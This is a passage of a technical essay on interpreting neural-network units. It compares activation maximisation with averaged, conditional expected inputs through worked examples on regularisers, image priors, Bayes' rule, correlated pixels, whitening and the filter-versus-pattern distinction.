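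In 2015 Google researchers introduced jitter, a random shift of the image before each step, and others added small rotations and changes of scale. The search then in effect maximises the average of a(τ(x)) over random transformations τ. A pattern that activates the unit only in one exact position adds little to this average. For example, a one-pixel shift turns a checkerboard into its negative, whereas a broad shape still overlaps itself after the shift. Jitter, unlike blurring, allows sharp edges as long as the unit still responds when they move slightly.

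*SALVE* (2025) still uses these tools to visualise learned combinations of units in an image classifier. It starts from random noise and combines a norm penalty and total variation with random jitter, scaling and rotation. These tools are limited because they act only on neighbouring pixels. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made this way for "bell pepper" may show several scattered shiny green fragments but no whole pepper. The picture alone isn't enough to tell whether the network has learned only the fragments or the search added them because extra fragments are an easy way to raise the activation.

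### Searching in Fourier coordinates

Any image is a sum of striped waves, each with a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where they lie). In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. In 2017, Olah and colleagues used this fact to change the coordinates of the search without changing the objective.

Suppose a wave has a typical strength s in photographs. The search adjusts z = x/s instead of the wave's actual strength x. The gradient with respect to z is s times the gradient with respect to x, and any change in z changes x by s times as much, so each step in x is s² times as large as it would be if the search adjusted x directly. If a fine wave is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one, it grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient with respect to x. Olah and colleagues made a similar correction for correlations between colour channels.

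They note that this is not quite a regulariser. The activation still peaks at the same inputs, and high frequencies can still build up if the gradient keeps reinforcing them. But it changes which peak the search reaches first and how much noise has built up by the time the search stops. For a linear unit with inputs of fixed length, there is only one peak, so a search run to the end would give the filter in any coordinates.

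A 2023 method called MACO (magnitude-constrained optimisation) replaced this with a strict rule. It fixes the magnitude of every wave at the value for a typical image and adjusts only the phases, so excess high frequencies cannot appear. Typical magnitudes are far from enough to make a photograph, because an image that combines them with random phases looks like a bank of cloud. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses MACO to picture groups of hidden units, therefore goes too far in describing it as ensuring that the image remains within the distribution of natural images.

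### Searching through an image generator

A stronger restriction is to search only among images that a second network can generate. In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues trained a generator G that turns a code h, a list of 4,096 numbers, into an image. They searched for the code that maximises the unit's activation, a(G(h)), using the chain rule to pass the gradient back through the unit's network and then through the generator. Each step in the code changes many pixels together, so whole objects appear instead of scattered fragments.

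The result is far easier to recognise, but some of its features may come from the generator rather than the unit. If the picture generated for a unit contains an eye, the unit may respond to eyes, or the generator may draw eyes whenever it draws fur. Nguyen and colleagues partly addressed this concern by training a classifier on images with swapped colour channels. The generator's pictures for that classifier's units had the swapped colours, so the generator had not simply imposed the colours of ordinary photographs. The test covers only colour, and a generator might still impose which objects appear together.

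Recent work has replaced these generators with diffusion models, which make images by removing noise in stages. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps a diffusion model called Stable Diffusion frozen and adjusts the text prompt until the resulting image activates the chosen units. This confines the search to what a prompt can convey, a bottleneck that Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) criticise in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their objection seems strongest for units that detect textures or curves with no everyday name. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) uses activation maximisation to visualise a diffusion model's own internal features. It starts from an image already steered towards the feature and performs gradient ascent on the model's compressed version of that image.

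### Matching real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches an image to a set of reference images instead of maximising the activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the patches of training images that activate it most, each from a different image. The method adjusts a new image until the units in earlier layers have the same distribution of values on it as on the references.

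The comparison sorts each image's values and pairs them in order, smallest with smallest. Suppose a channel, meaning one filter applied at every position, gives the values 5, 1 and 9 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 4 and 3 in the reference. The targets for 5, 1 and 9 are then 3, 2 and 4. The mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 25)/3 = 10, and most of it comes from the 9. Ordinary activation maximisation would raise that 9 further or repeat it across the image. Here both changes would increase the error, unless the references contain the same repetition. With several references, the method averages their sorted values.

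For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues multiply each earlier activation by a relevance score before matching it to the references. Without this weighting, the optimised input would also copy things that merely accompany the pattern, such as the grass behind an animal's ear. To compute the scores, they work backwards from the hidden unit and divide its activation among the earlier units that contributed to it. The objective also includes small norm and total-variation penalties.

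They measured the results mainly on class outputs. For ResNet50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, the table shows how often the network and a separate model, CLIP, each recognised the intended class.

| Pictures | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier coordinates | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

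The 21.3% is striking because that search maximised the score of the class in question. Even when a class's score is high, another class can evidently score higher, as with the hartebeest and the impala.

VITAL uses photographs of a class as its references for that class, so much of what makes its pictures recognisable may come from the dataset. For another network tested, a vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's pictures and 64.8% of the real photographs. Pictures that CLIP recognises more often than real photographs are very typical of their class, but that doesn't show what the network relies on. People in a 58-person study also preferred VITAL's pictures.

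For hidden units, VITAL has much in common with the conditional expected input. Like the Neuron Feature, it summarises the crops that activate a unit most strongly, but it averages sorted activations inside the network instead of pixels, so patterns in different positions don't blur one another. It also depends on the dataset, as the Neuron Feature does, except where the relevance scores remove that dependence.

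### One update for maximising and sampling

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016), showed that most of these searches are special cases of a single update. They started from Langevin sampling, a way to draw examples from a distribution by repeatedly stepping towards more probable inputs and adding noise:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (σ²/2) ∇log p(xₜ) + noise of variance σ².

If σ is small, the inputs visited over a long run occur about as often as p(x) prescribes. To sample the inputs that switch a unit on, one replaces p(x) with p(x | h=1). By Bayes' rule,

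log p(x | h=1) = log p(x) + log p(h=1 | x) − log p(h=1),

and the last term has no gradient because it doesn't depend on x. Giving each remaining part its own multiplier leads to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ ∇log p(xₜ) + ε₂ ∇log p(h=1 | xₜ) + noise of variance ε₃².

The first added term, the prior, moves x towards common inputs. The second moves x towards inputs for which the unit is more likely to be on. The noise keeps x moving among these inputs.

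Setting (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃) to (0, 1, 0) gives plain activation maximisation, which in effect treats all images as equally probable. A norm penalty corresponds to (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian p(x), and blur and total variation roughly approximate other priors. Nguyen and colleagues used a denoising autoencoder as a learned prior. The autoencoder turns x into a cleaned-up version R(x), and the difference R(x) − x points approximately towards more probable images.

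For a sigmoid unit, the activation term is (1 − s)∇a, where s is the probability of being on. Unlike the gradient of s, this term is strong when the unit is almost certainly off. It fades once the unit is almost certainly on, and the prior and the noise then determine how x changes. Maximising a(x) instead has no (1 − s) factor to weaken the gradient, so x keeps moving towards more extreme inputs.

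A graded unit needs a different weighting, so Zhou and colleagues multiply p(x) by exp(βa(x)), where a larger β favours strong activations more. They prove that, among distributions with a given average activation, the resulting distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p(x). For β = 1, a linear unit w·x, and 784 independent Gaussian pixels with mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient of its log has an activation term w and a prior term −x.

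- With the activation term alone, x moves along w for ever.
- Adding the prior makes x settle at exactly w.
- Adding noise as well gives samples scattered around w, with a variance of about 1 in every pixel.

If ‖w‖ = 5, activation maximisation settles on an image of length 5, while a typical sample has a length of about 28. The most probable image is therefore much smoother than nearly all the images it is supposed to represent.

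Maximising and sampling are thus best treated as settings of one procedure, but they give different results. In the umbrella example, using the activation term alone gives 40 mm, the rainfall at which an umbrella is most likely. Adding the prior at full weight gives 2 mm, the most common rainfall on umbrella days. Adding noise as well produces umbrella days in their true proportions, and their average rainfall is the conditional expected input, 5.4 mm. Researchers call both of the first two settings "activation maximisation", so a reader may expect a picture to show the input that activates the unit most strongly. If the picture was made with a strong image prior, it may instead show a common input that activates the unit.

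In practice, the plug-and-play images are only loosely samples. The method omits the step in exact sampling that sometimes rejects a move. The multipliers also depart from the theory, in which the noise variance should be twice ε₂. Nguyen and colleagues got the best images by searching over generator codes with ε₂ set to 1 and ε₃ to 10⁻¹⁷, which adds practically no noise. For a hidden unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, this version still produced human faces, dog faces and house windows that barely resemble a face. The images are good evidence that all these things activate the unit, but they don't reliably show how often each does so, and their average would not be a trustworthy estimate of E[x | h=1].

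## When should the two methods give the same answer?

Averaging and activation maximisation both depend on how likely the unit is to be on for each input, and Bayes' rule connects them:

p(h=1 | x) = p(x | h=1) p(h=1) / p(x).

The factor p(h=1) is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which input gives the highest activation. Activation maximisation therefore looks for the input with the largest ratio p(x | h=1)/p(x), which compares how common an input is when the unit is on with how common it is in general. (For a graded unit, this assumes only that a higher activation means a higher chance of being on.) Averaging uses p(x | h=1) without dividing by p(x).

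### A fox, a deer and an empty clearing

Suppose a network only ever receives three different pictures from a forest camera, one of which shows a fox. One hidden unit always turns on for the fox picture and sometimes for the other two.

| Picture | Frequency | Chance that the unit is on | Share of "on" occasions | Ratio of share to frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 62% | 0.7 |
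| Deer | 0.09 | 0.50 | 31% | 3.4 |
| Fox | 0.01 | 1.00 | 7% | 6.9 |

The unit is on with probability 0.09 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.145. When it is on, the picture is an empty clearing about 62% of the time, a deer 31% and a fox 7%, so the typical picture is the empty clearing. The average picture is a clearing with a faint deer and a barely visible fox, whereas activation maximisation returns the fox.

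If the three chances are instead 0.0001, 0.001 and 1.0, the fox's share rises to 98%, so the average is almost exactly the fox and the two methods agree. The fox was already the best input for the original unit, but the changed unit comes on more rarely for anything else.

To see how rare that must be, let x⁺ be the best input and q the unit's chance of being on averaged over all other inputs. Then

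share of x⁺ / share of the rest = p(x⁺)/(1 − p(x⁺)) × p(h=1 | x⁺)/q.

For the fox to have a 95% share, the left side must be 19, so q can be at most 1 in 1,900. If the fox appeared in only one picture per million, q would have to be below 1 in 19 million. Agreement is therefore hardest for units that respond to rare things. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so x⁺ should stand for a group of very similar images, but the arithmetic is the same.

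One could also estimate the ratio from data. *Opening the black box of neural nets*, a 2018 paper on networks that classify particle-physics events, points out that the inputs above a high activation threshold are only meaningful when compared with the background distribution of inputs. Neuroscientists make this comparison with histograms. In *The tuning of tuning*, the researchers multiplied each stimulus by the spike-triggered average, did the same for an equal number of randomly chosen stimuli, and used the ratio of the two distributions to recover how the chance of a spike depends on the stimulus. But with limited samples the distributions can be too uneven to divide, so they used the difference between the two means instead. The problem is worst for rare inputs. A kind of input that occurs once in a thousand will be missing from 37% of samples of 1,000, which makes its estimated ratio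 0/0. Gradient ascent avoids this because the network computes a(x) for any input, however rare.

### The same two probabilities in verbal descriptions

The same two conditional probabilities appear when researchers describe units in words, as many now do. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is on for pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One can score a description by the share of "on" pictures that fit it, p(concept | on), or by the share of fitting pictures that turn the unit on, p(on | concept).

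| Description | p(concept given on) | p(on given concept) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the score p(concept | on) is as high for "animal", which is too general, as it is for "pet". The average has the same weakness, because it includes whatever the "on" inputs share with all the others. The score p(on | concept) doesn't penalise a label for being too specific, so "dog" scores as well as "pet". Similarly, a search may return a single dog for a unit that responds equally to cats. Only "pet" gets a perfect score on both measures. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common test is to show people highly activating inputs and ask whether the description fits, which measures only p(concept | on).

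*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses both directions in turn. The method clusters the 20 inputs that activate a unit most and uses a vision-language model to propose a concept for each cluster. It then generates new images of each concept and measures how often they activate the unit. For the original forest unit, this test would show that "clearing" is a poor description, since only a tenth of clearing pictures activate the unit.

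### The argument of 2009

Erhan and colleagues used the identity to argue that the two methods are linked. Assume that p(x | h=1) sits entirely on one point, x⁺. The average is then x⁺. The ratio p(x | h=1)/p(x) is zero everywhere except at x⁺, so x⁺ is also the input that maximises the chance of the unit being on. They add, without proof, that the results should still be very similar if p(x | h=1) "concentrates sufficiently" around x⁺ compared to p(x). They also note that the nonlinearities in a network could easily make the assumption false.

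For a sigmoid unit, the exact assumption is never true unless p(x) puts all its probability on one point, because a sigmoid is never zero and so every input that occurs has some share of the "on" occasions. Otherwise the assumption can hold only approximately, and approximate concentration does not guarantee that activation maximisation finds the input that dominates the "on" occasions. The selective forest unit would show this if its chance of switching on for the fox were 0.98 instead of 1, and if there were a fourth picture, a patch of static, that occurred once in a billion and always switched the unit on. The fox would still have 98% of the "on" occasions and the static about one in ten million. The average would still be a fox, but activation maximisation would return the static.

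### Concentrated compared with p(x)

The comparison with p(x) matters for the average too. If 99.9% of a camera's pictures show the same empty clearing, then p(x | h=1) is highly concentrated even for a unit that comes on at random. The average is a sharp picture of the clearing, but the ratio p(x | h=1)/p(x) is 1 for every picture, so there is no unique maximising input.

An example with a single input, brightness, shows how the two kinds of concentration differ. Suppose brightness in the data follows a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation s, and the unit's chance of being on follows a bell curve centred on brightness 1 with width t. Multiplying the curves shows that p(x | h=1) is another bell curve, centred on s²/(s² + t²).

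- With varied data and a selective unit (s = 1, t = 0.1), the centre is at 0.99.
- With uniform data and an unselective unit (s = 0.1, t = 1), the centre is at 0.01.

In both cases p(x | h=1) has a width of about 0.1, so the images that make up the average look equally consistent. Activation maximisation gives 1 both times, but the average agrees with it only when the data are varied and the unit is selective. A sharp average is therefore weak evidence that the two methods agree unless we also know how much the inputs vary overall.

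### The fixed length

The 2009 search fixes the input's length at the dataset average, so it can't return an x⁺ of any other length. A handwritten 1 has less ink than an 8, so if the search converges to the shape of a 1, the strokes must be brighter than usual to reach that length.

The average of several inputs is also shorter than the inputs are on average, unless they all point in the same direction. For example, two images of length 1 at right angles to each other have an average of length 0.71. The two methods can therefore give the same pattern with different contrast, so it makes sense to compare the directions of their results, not the lengths. An average of digits also cannot contain negative brightnesses, which Erhan and colleagues allowed in their maximising inputs.

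Another way to handle length is to rescale the data. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) searches 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for those that most activate a "digital twin", a model that predicts the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual system. The researchers first gave all the images the same length within each neuron's receptive field (the part of the image that affects it), so that contrast would not affect which images ranked highest. They also recorded the least activating images, because many of these neurons have a raised baseline and particular features suppress them. Such neurons respond to many images in a graded, roughly linear way, so the 2009 assumption of concentration would fit them poorly.

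### Inputs that never occur

In the earlier example, the static occurred once in a billion pictures. If it never occurred, p(x) would be exactly zero and Bayes' rule would give 0/0, but the network would still assign the static an activation and the search could still return it. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how strongly the two methods can disagree because of such inputs. They added an extra term to each of the 512 units in one layer of ResNet50, with a strongly negative bias that kept the term at zero on natural images. Optimised images usually activate units far more strongly than natural ones do, so the term became nonzero during the search and steered it. The search then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units, while the network's accuracy didn't change. Each unit's activations on natural images also stayed the same, so its conditional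 expected input over those images would too.

Ordinary networks are not built this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified classifier, Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations in every layer for the class's maximising input with those for its photographs. On their scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and photographs of different classes score 0. The maximising inputs scored close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The test used output units rather than hidden units, and an unusual input can still contain the right pattern. But even with the regularised method of Olah and colleagues, the search produced inputs that most layers processed differently from the photographs that would enter an average.

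Adding log p(x) to the objective keeps the search closer to the data but can change the answer, as in the umbrella example. Suppose the search in the original forest example maximises log p(h=1 | x) + λ log p(x), where λ is the weight on the prior. It returns the fox for λ below 0.32, the deer for λ between 0.32 and 0.70, and the clearing for λ above 0.70.

The quality of the model of p(x) also matters. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, warn that if the model is too crude, the best input may lie far from the data. If it is overfitted, the search in effect maximises p(x) and can hide the network's mistakes. They recommend erring towards a crude model when checking a network for faults, and avoiding one when the aim is a representative example of something the network has learned correctly. If the model only ruled out unlikely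 inputs and did not favour some likely inputs over others, the fox would still be the best input.

### Above the first hidden layer

A deep belief network adds another difference between the methods. The clamping procedure samples from the model by working down towards the image, while activation maximisation uses the unit's probability of being on, which the network computes by working up from the image. With one hidden layer, the two calculations belong to the same probability distribution and Bayes' rule holds exactly, but with more layers the upward calculation is only an approximation.

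Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, illustrate the difficulty with a house that suddenly jumps. The cause could be an earthquake or a collision with a truck, both very rare. Given that the house jumped, each cause has a probability of about 50%, but the chance of both is only about 0.005% in their example, because either one is enough to explain the jump. The upward pass treats hidden units in a layer as independent given the layer below, so even with the right 50% for each cause, it would put the chance of both at 25%. A unit in the next layer that responds to the combination would then come on far too often.

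Training is designed to reduce such errors but doesn't remove them. Hinton and colleagues fix a layer's upward weights before training the next layer, and accept that later changes higher up may make the upward calculation incorrect. Erhan and colleagues mention the approximation in a footnote and don't measure its effect. Averaging inputs from a dataset, using the upward pass to determine when the unit is on, avoids this particular mismatch because both methods then use the same a(x).

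### Raising the threshold

For a graded unit, a stricter threshold for "on" brings the average input closer to the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. In the umbrella data, for example, we could average the rainfall on all days, with or without an umbrella, when the chance of an umbrella reaches a given threshold. Raising the threshold would bring this average closer to the rainfall on the days when an umbrella is most likely.

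| Threshold | First town: days included | First town: mean rainfall | Drier town: days included | Drier town: mean rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.7 mm | 1,000 | 0.3 mm |
| 50% | 300 | 5.7 mm | 70 | 4.3 mm |
| 90% | 100 | 13 mm | 20 | 10 mm |
| 100% | 10 | 40 mm | 0 | – |

As the threshold rises, the average in the first town climbs to 40 mm, the same answer as activation maximisation. In the drier town, it stops at 10 mm because no wetter day occurred. On any finite dataset without ties, raising the threshold moves the average from the overall mean to the single example with the highest activation. That example is guaranteed to maximise the activation only among the inputs in the dataset.

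For images, the difference can be large. The linear unit from the noise calculations has 784 weights and ‖w‖ = 1. The best of 1 million noise images would give it an activation of about 4.9, whereas an input of the same length pointing along the filter gives 28. That top noise image is about 80 degrees away from the filter and looks like static. An average over tens of thousands of images that activate the unit less strongly points within about 11 degrees of the filter. Raising the threshold too far therefore makes the two methods agree less, because too few images are left for the noise to cancel.

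A very high threshold also leaves out much of what the unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that a unit's highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of its causal effect in the network, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports that changing the threshold changes a unit's explanation. When the two pictures agree only at a very high threshold, their agreement comes largely from the choice of threshold.

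### The conditions

The two methods can also agree without extreme concentration. By Chichilnisky's mirror argument, the average of the white-noise images that activate a first-layer unit points along the unit's filter, as does the maximising input, even if half of all images activate the unit. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, point out that if the input distribution isn't symmetric, the average is typically biased, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Correlated pixels are a common cause. Asymmetry also makes the mean rainfall on umbrella days higher than the most common value.

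For a general unit, the two methods should give nearly the same picture if the following conditions hold:

- The unit is selective relative to p(x). Its chance of being on must be higher near x⁺ than elsewhere by a factor much larger than the one by which other inputs outnumber those near x⁺.
- p(x | h=1) has one peak, at x⁺. With two peaks, the average can fall between them, on an input that doesn't activate the unit.
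- p(x | h=1) is roughly symmetric about that peak. The less selective the unit, the more this matters.
- The search covers only inputs that occur, at the lengths at which they occur. Even a perfectly symmetric and very selective unit can fail this condition, since its behaviour on natural inputs doesn't determine its behaviour on the rest.

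## What happens when the inputs are correlated?

Suppose a first-layer unit has a single filter w and response r = g(w·x), where g is an increasing function. Its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, written x ~ N(0, Σ). Even for a unit this simple, averaging and activation maximisation generally give different pictures if the pixels are correlated, and we can calculate the difference exactly.

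### The average points along Σw

The response-weighted average is E[x r(x)] / E[r(x)]. A result called Stein's lemma gives the numerator. The Gaussian density p(x) is proportional to exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x), so its gradient is −Σ⁻¹x p(x), and therefore x p(x) = −Σ∇p(x). Substituting this into the expectation gives

E[x r(x)] = −Σ ∫ r(x) ∇p(x) dx = Σ ∫ p(x) ∇r(x) dx = Σ E[∇r(x)].

The middle step is integration by parts, and the boundary term vanishes because p(x) falls to zero far from the origin. Hong and colleagues use the same identity to analyse model nerve cells. For the unit here, ∇r(x) = g′(w·x) w, so

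E[x r] / E[r] = (E[g′(w·x)] / E[r]) Σw.

The factor in brackets is a positive number, provided the responses are never negative. The shape of g therefore affects only the contrast of the average, which always points in the direction of Σw. An on/off unit has no slope at its threshold, but the result still holds if we treat the unit as a very steep sigmoid.

Activation maximisation with a fixed input length gives the direction of the weight vector w. The conditional expected input has the direction of Σw, where Σ is the input covariance, so the two match only if w is an eigenvector of Σ. For white noise, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and every direction is an eigenvector, which is why averaging noise inputs conditional on a first-layer unit's activation recovers its filter.

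In photographs, the eigenvectors of Σ are approximately striped waves, and the coarse waves are much stronger than the fine ones. If a filter gives equal weight to a coarse wave and a fine wave that is typically a tenth as strong, the coarse wave is 100 times stronger than the fine one in Σw. An edge detector's average over photographs is therefore blurrier than its filter, even if every photograph is perfectly aligned.

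### Two correlated pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The unit has weights w = (1, 0), so it depends only on the first pixel, and it is on when x₁ exceeds 0.

Across the inputs that switch the unit on, the mean of x₁ is 0.80. For any given x₁, the mean of x₂ is 0.8 times as large, so E[x | h=1] = (0.80, 0.64). This points 39 degrees away from w. The second pixel has no influence on the unit and appears in the average only because it tends to be bright when the first pixel is. A higher threshold doesn't help:

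| Threshold on x₁ | Average input | Angle to w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.80, 0.64) | 39° |
| 1 | (1.53, 1.22) | 39° |
| 2 | (2.37, 1.90) | 39° |
| 3 | (3.28, 2.63) | 39° |

Raising the threshold brought the average closer to the maximising input in the umbrella example, where rainfall was the only input. It doesn't do so here, because x₂ stays correlated with x₁ however bright x₁ becomes. If the correlation were −0.8, the average would be (0.80, −0.64), even though the unit would be the same.

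The filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the two exceptions, because they are eigenvectors of this Σ, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2. For those units, the average and the maximising input have the same direction. But if we scale both filters to length 1, the average has length 1.07 for the first and 0.36 for the second. The difference between two strongly correlated pixels is usually small, so the average for a unit that detects it is faint.

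### Changing what the search counts as small

One can make the search agree with the average by penalising improbable inputs. For this Gaussian, log p(x) is −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. Maximising w·x + λ log p(x) means setting the gradient w − λΣ⁻¹x to zero, which gives

x* = Σw / λ.

A search that holds xᵀΣ⁻¹x fixed, instead of the ordinary length, ends in the same direction. This quantity is a squared length measured relative to the spread of the data, so a step of a given ordinary length counts as shorter in directions where the data vary more.

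In the two-pixel example, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) both give an activation of 1. Their ordinary squared lengths are 1 and 1.64, so a search with a norm penalty scores (1, 0) higher. Measured relative to the data's covariance, their squared lengths are 2.78 and 1, so a search that penalises this length scores (1, 0.8) higher. The data density is also 2.4 times as high at (1, 0.8). Both searches use the same unit, so the average and the maximising input differ only because of the regulariser.

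The choice of coordinates for the search can have a similar effect. The Fourier coordinates that Olah and colleagues introduced multiply each wave's step by roughly that wave's variance in photographs. For a linear unit, a search that starts from a blank image with no limit on its length therefore moves approximately along Σw at every step, even though its objective contains no prior. Penalties on blurriness or total variation match Σ less closely, so there is no reason to expect them to lead exactly to Σw.

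### Whitening the average

One can also correct the average instead of changing the search. Multiplying (0.80, 0.64) by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.80, 0), which points in the same direction as w. In practice, one estimates Σ from the same inputs. Borji and Lin note that the corrected average is then equivalent to a least-squares regression of the responses on the inputs. This makes sense because a regression weight measures how the response changes with one pixel while the others stay the same.

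We can see where the disagreement comes from by transforming the inputs to z = Σ^(−1/2)x, whose components are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Because z is white noise, the average and the maximising input have the same direction in these coordinates, which is (0.89, 0.45) in the example. Multiplying this vector by Σ^(1/2) converts it back to pixels as an input, (1, 0.8), while multiplying it by Σ^(−1/2) converts it back as a filter, (1, 0). Anyone who whitens a dataset, averages the whitened images and shows the result without converting it back to pixels gets a third picture, 27 degrees from w.

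The correction makes sampling errors worse, because Σ⁻¹ divides each wave in the average, along with its error, by the wave's variance. If the finest waves have a ten-thousandth of the variance of the coarsest, their errors after the correction are 100 times as large. Also, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST image, so their variance is zero and Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant κ to every diagonal entry of Σ before inverting it. With κ = 0.2, the corrected average in the two-pixel example is 16 degrees from w. With a very large κ, the correction barely changes the average's direction, and the angle returns to 39 degrees. Choosing κ is therefore much like choosing a regulariser for the search.

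For a unit in a deeper layer, the whitened average gives the unit's mean gradient, E[∇r(x)], just as a noise average does. This mean gradient need not resemble the input that maximises the unit's activation.

Correlations can also come from how a researcher selects the inputs. In *What causes a neuron to spike?*, Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall studied a simulated cell that adds up incoming current, slowly leaks it, and resets to zero after each spike. They knew its true filter, which decays exponentially over about 10 milliseconds. Even with white noise as input, the spike-triggered average did not match the filter, because each reset wipes out the effect of earlier current. They then kept only spikes that followed at least 75 milliseconds of silence. This average didn't match either, because a silent period excludes any current that would have caused a spike, so the remaining currents are no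 longer white. They recovered the filter by comparing covariances instead of means. A feedforward network has no memory, so it avoids the reset problem. But the selection problem could arise if a researcher averaged only those images on which some other unit was off.

### What if the inputs are not Gaussian?

The result does not need a Gaussian distribution. All inputs with the same value of w·x cause the same response, so the response-weighted average is a mixture of the averages E[x | w·x = s] for different values of s. If each of these lies on one line through the origin, the mixture lies on it too. For inputs with mean zero, the requirement is

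E[x | w·x = s] = s Σw / (wᵀΣw).

This holds for every elliptical distribution, meaning one whose density depends only on xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Whitening makes such a distribution radially symmetric, so Chichilnisky's mirror argument applies.

Statisticians call this requirement the linearity condition of sliced inverse regression. *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction* (Li, 1991) introduced the method to find the directions in x that a response depends on. The method sorts the examples by response, cuts the sorted list into slices, and averages the whitened inputs in each slice. It then finds the direction in which these averages vary most and converts it back into a filter to estimate w. Each slice average is an expected input conditioned on a range of responses instead of on h = 1. *Slicing Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) proved that this kind of estimate converges to the right direction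 even when g is unknown. Most of its results assume elliptical inputs. For other inputs, it gives an upper bound on the bias, which is small if the distribution is nearly elliptical.

An example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Let x₁ be Gaussian with variance 1, and let x₂ = x₁² − 1. Their correlation is zero, although x₁ completely determines x₂. The unit again has w = (1, 0).

- If the unit is on when x₁ > 0, the average is (0.80, 0), which is right.
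- If it is on when x₁ > 1, the average is (1.53, 1.53).
- If it is on when x₁ > 2, the average is (2.37, 4.75).

The variance of x₂ is 2, so multiplying by Σ⁻¹ halves the second component. The corrected averages for the higher thresholds are still 27 and 45 degrees away from w, because whitening removes only linear relationships between pixels and the relationship here is a curve. The threshold matters because the nonlinearity determines which part of the curve enters the average. Weighting the inputs by w·x, with no nonlinearity, gives E[x (w·x)] = Σw for any distribution with mean zero.

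With very many inputs, the linearity condition nearly holds for most directions w. But training tends to find directions in which the data have structure, and these seem the most likely exceptions.

### Filter and pattern

In the example so far, the average wrongly suggests that the unit uses x₂. A maximising input can mislead too, by suggesting that a pixel contains something it doesn't. Brain researchers made this mistake when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and took a large weight as a sign that the corresponding part of the brain was involved in the task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that a surgeon who trusted the weights could cut in the wrong place.

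In their simplest example there are two measurement channels. The first records a signal s, such as the brain's response to a stimulus, plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves exactly s, so the best filter is w = (1, −1). The second weight is as large in magnitude as the first, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

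Suppose s and d are independent, with variances S and D. The covariance matrix then has the rows (S + D, D) and (D, D), and

Σw = (S + D − D, D − D) = (S, 0).

The average points along (1, 0) however strong the heartbeat is, and this is the direction in which the signal appears in the recordings. The maximising input points along (1, −1), the direction used to extract the signal. Haufe and colleagues call the first direction the pattern and the second the filter.

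To get from one to the other, write y = w·x for the filter's output and look for a vector a such that x = a y + (a remainder uncorrelated with y). With x centred on zero, multiplying by y and averaging gives E[xy] = a var(y). Since E[xy] = Σw,

a = Σw / var(y) = cov(x, y) / var(y).

Haufe and colleagues prove, without assuming Gaussian inputs, that no other a meets the requirement. A hidden unit's conditional expected input, minus the overall mean, is also a pattern in this sense, because it is proportional to the covariance between the pixels and the unit's response, which takes the place of y. For elliptically distributed inputs and a single filter, the two patterns point in the same direction.

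For several filters, the formula becomes A = ΣWΣ_y⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, the columns of A are the patterns, and Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The factor Σ_y⁻¹ matters if the outputs are correlated. If two hidden units are often active together, the average input for each contains some of the other's pattern, and the joint formula separates the two patterns.

A second example in the same work shows that the misleading weight can be the larger one. Two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so their means differ only in the first channel, but the channels are negatively correlated within each class. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, the second 0.04, and the weighted combination 0.92. The second channel has twice the weight only because it cancels noise in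 the first. The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

Haufe and colleagues conclude that one can read a filter as a pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated, which they rarely are in real brain recordings. In general, the channels must also have equal variances, because multiplying w by a diagonal Σ with unequal entries still changes its direction.

The heartbeat filter (1, −1) shows how to change the input to raise the output, while the pattern (1, 0) shows what input to expect when the output is high, namely a raised x₁ and an ordinary x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 or lowering x₂ by 1 raises the output by 1, and raising both by 1 has no effect. One could not guess the effect of lowering x₂ or of raising both from the pattern alone. Someone who saw only the filter might wrongly expect x₂ to be low when the output is high.

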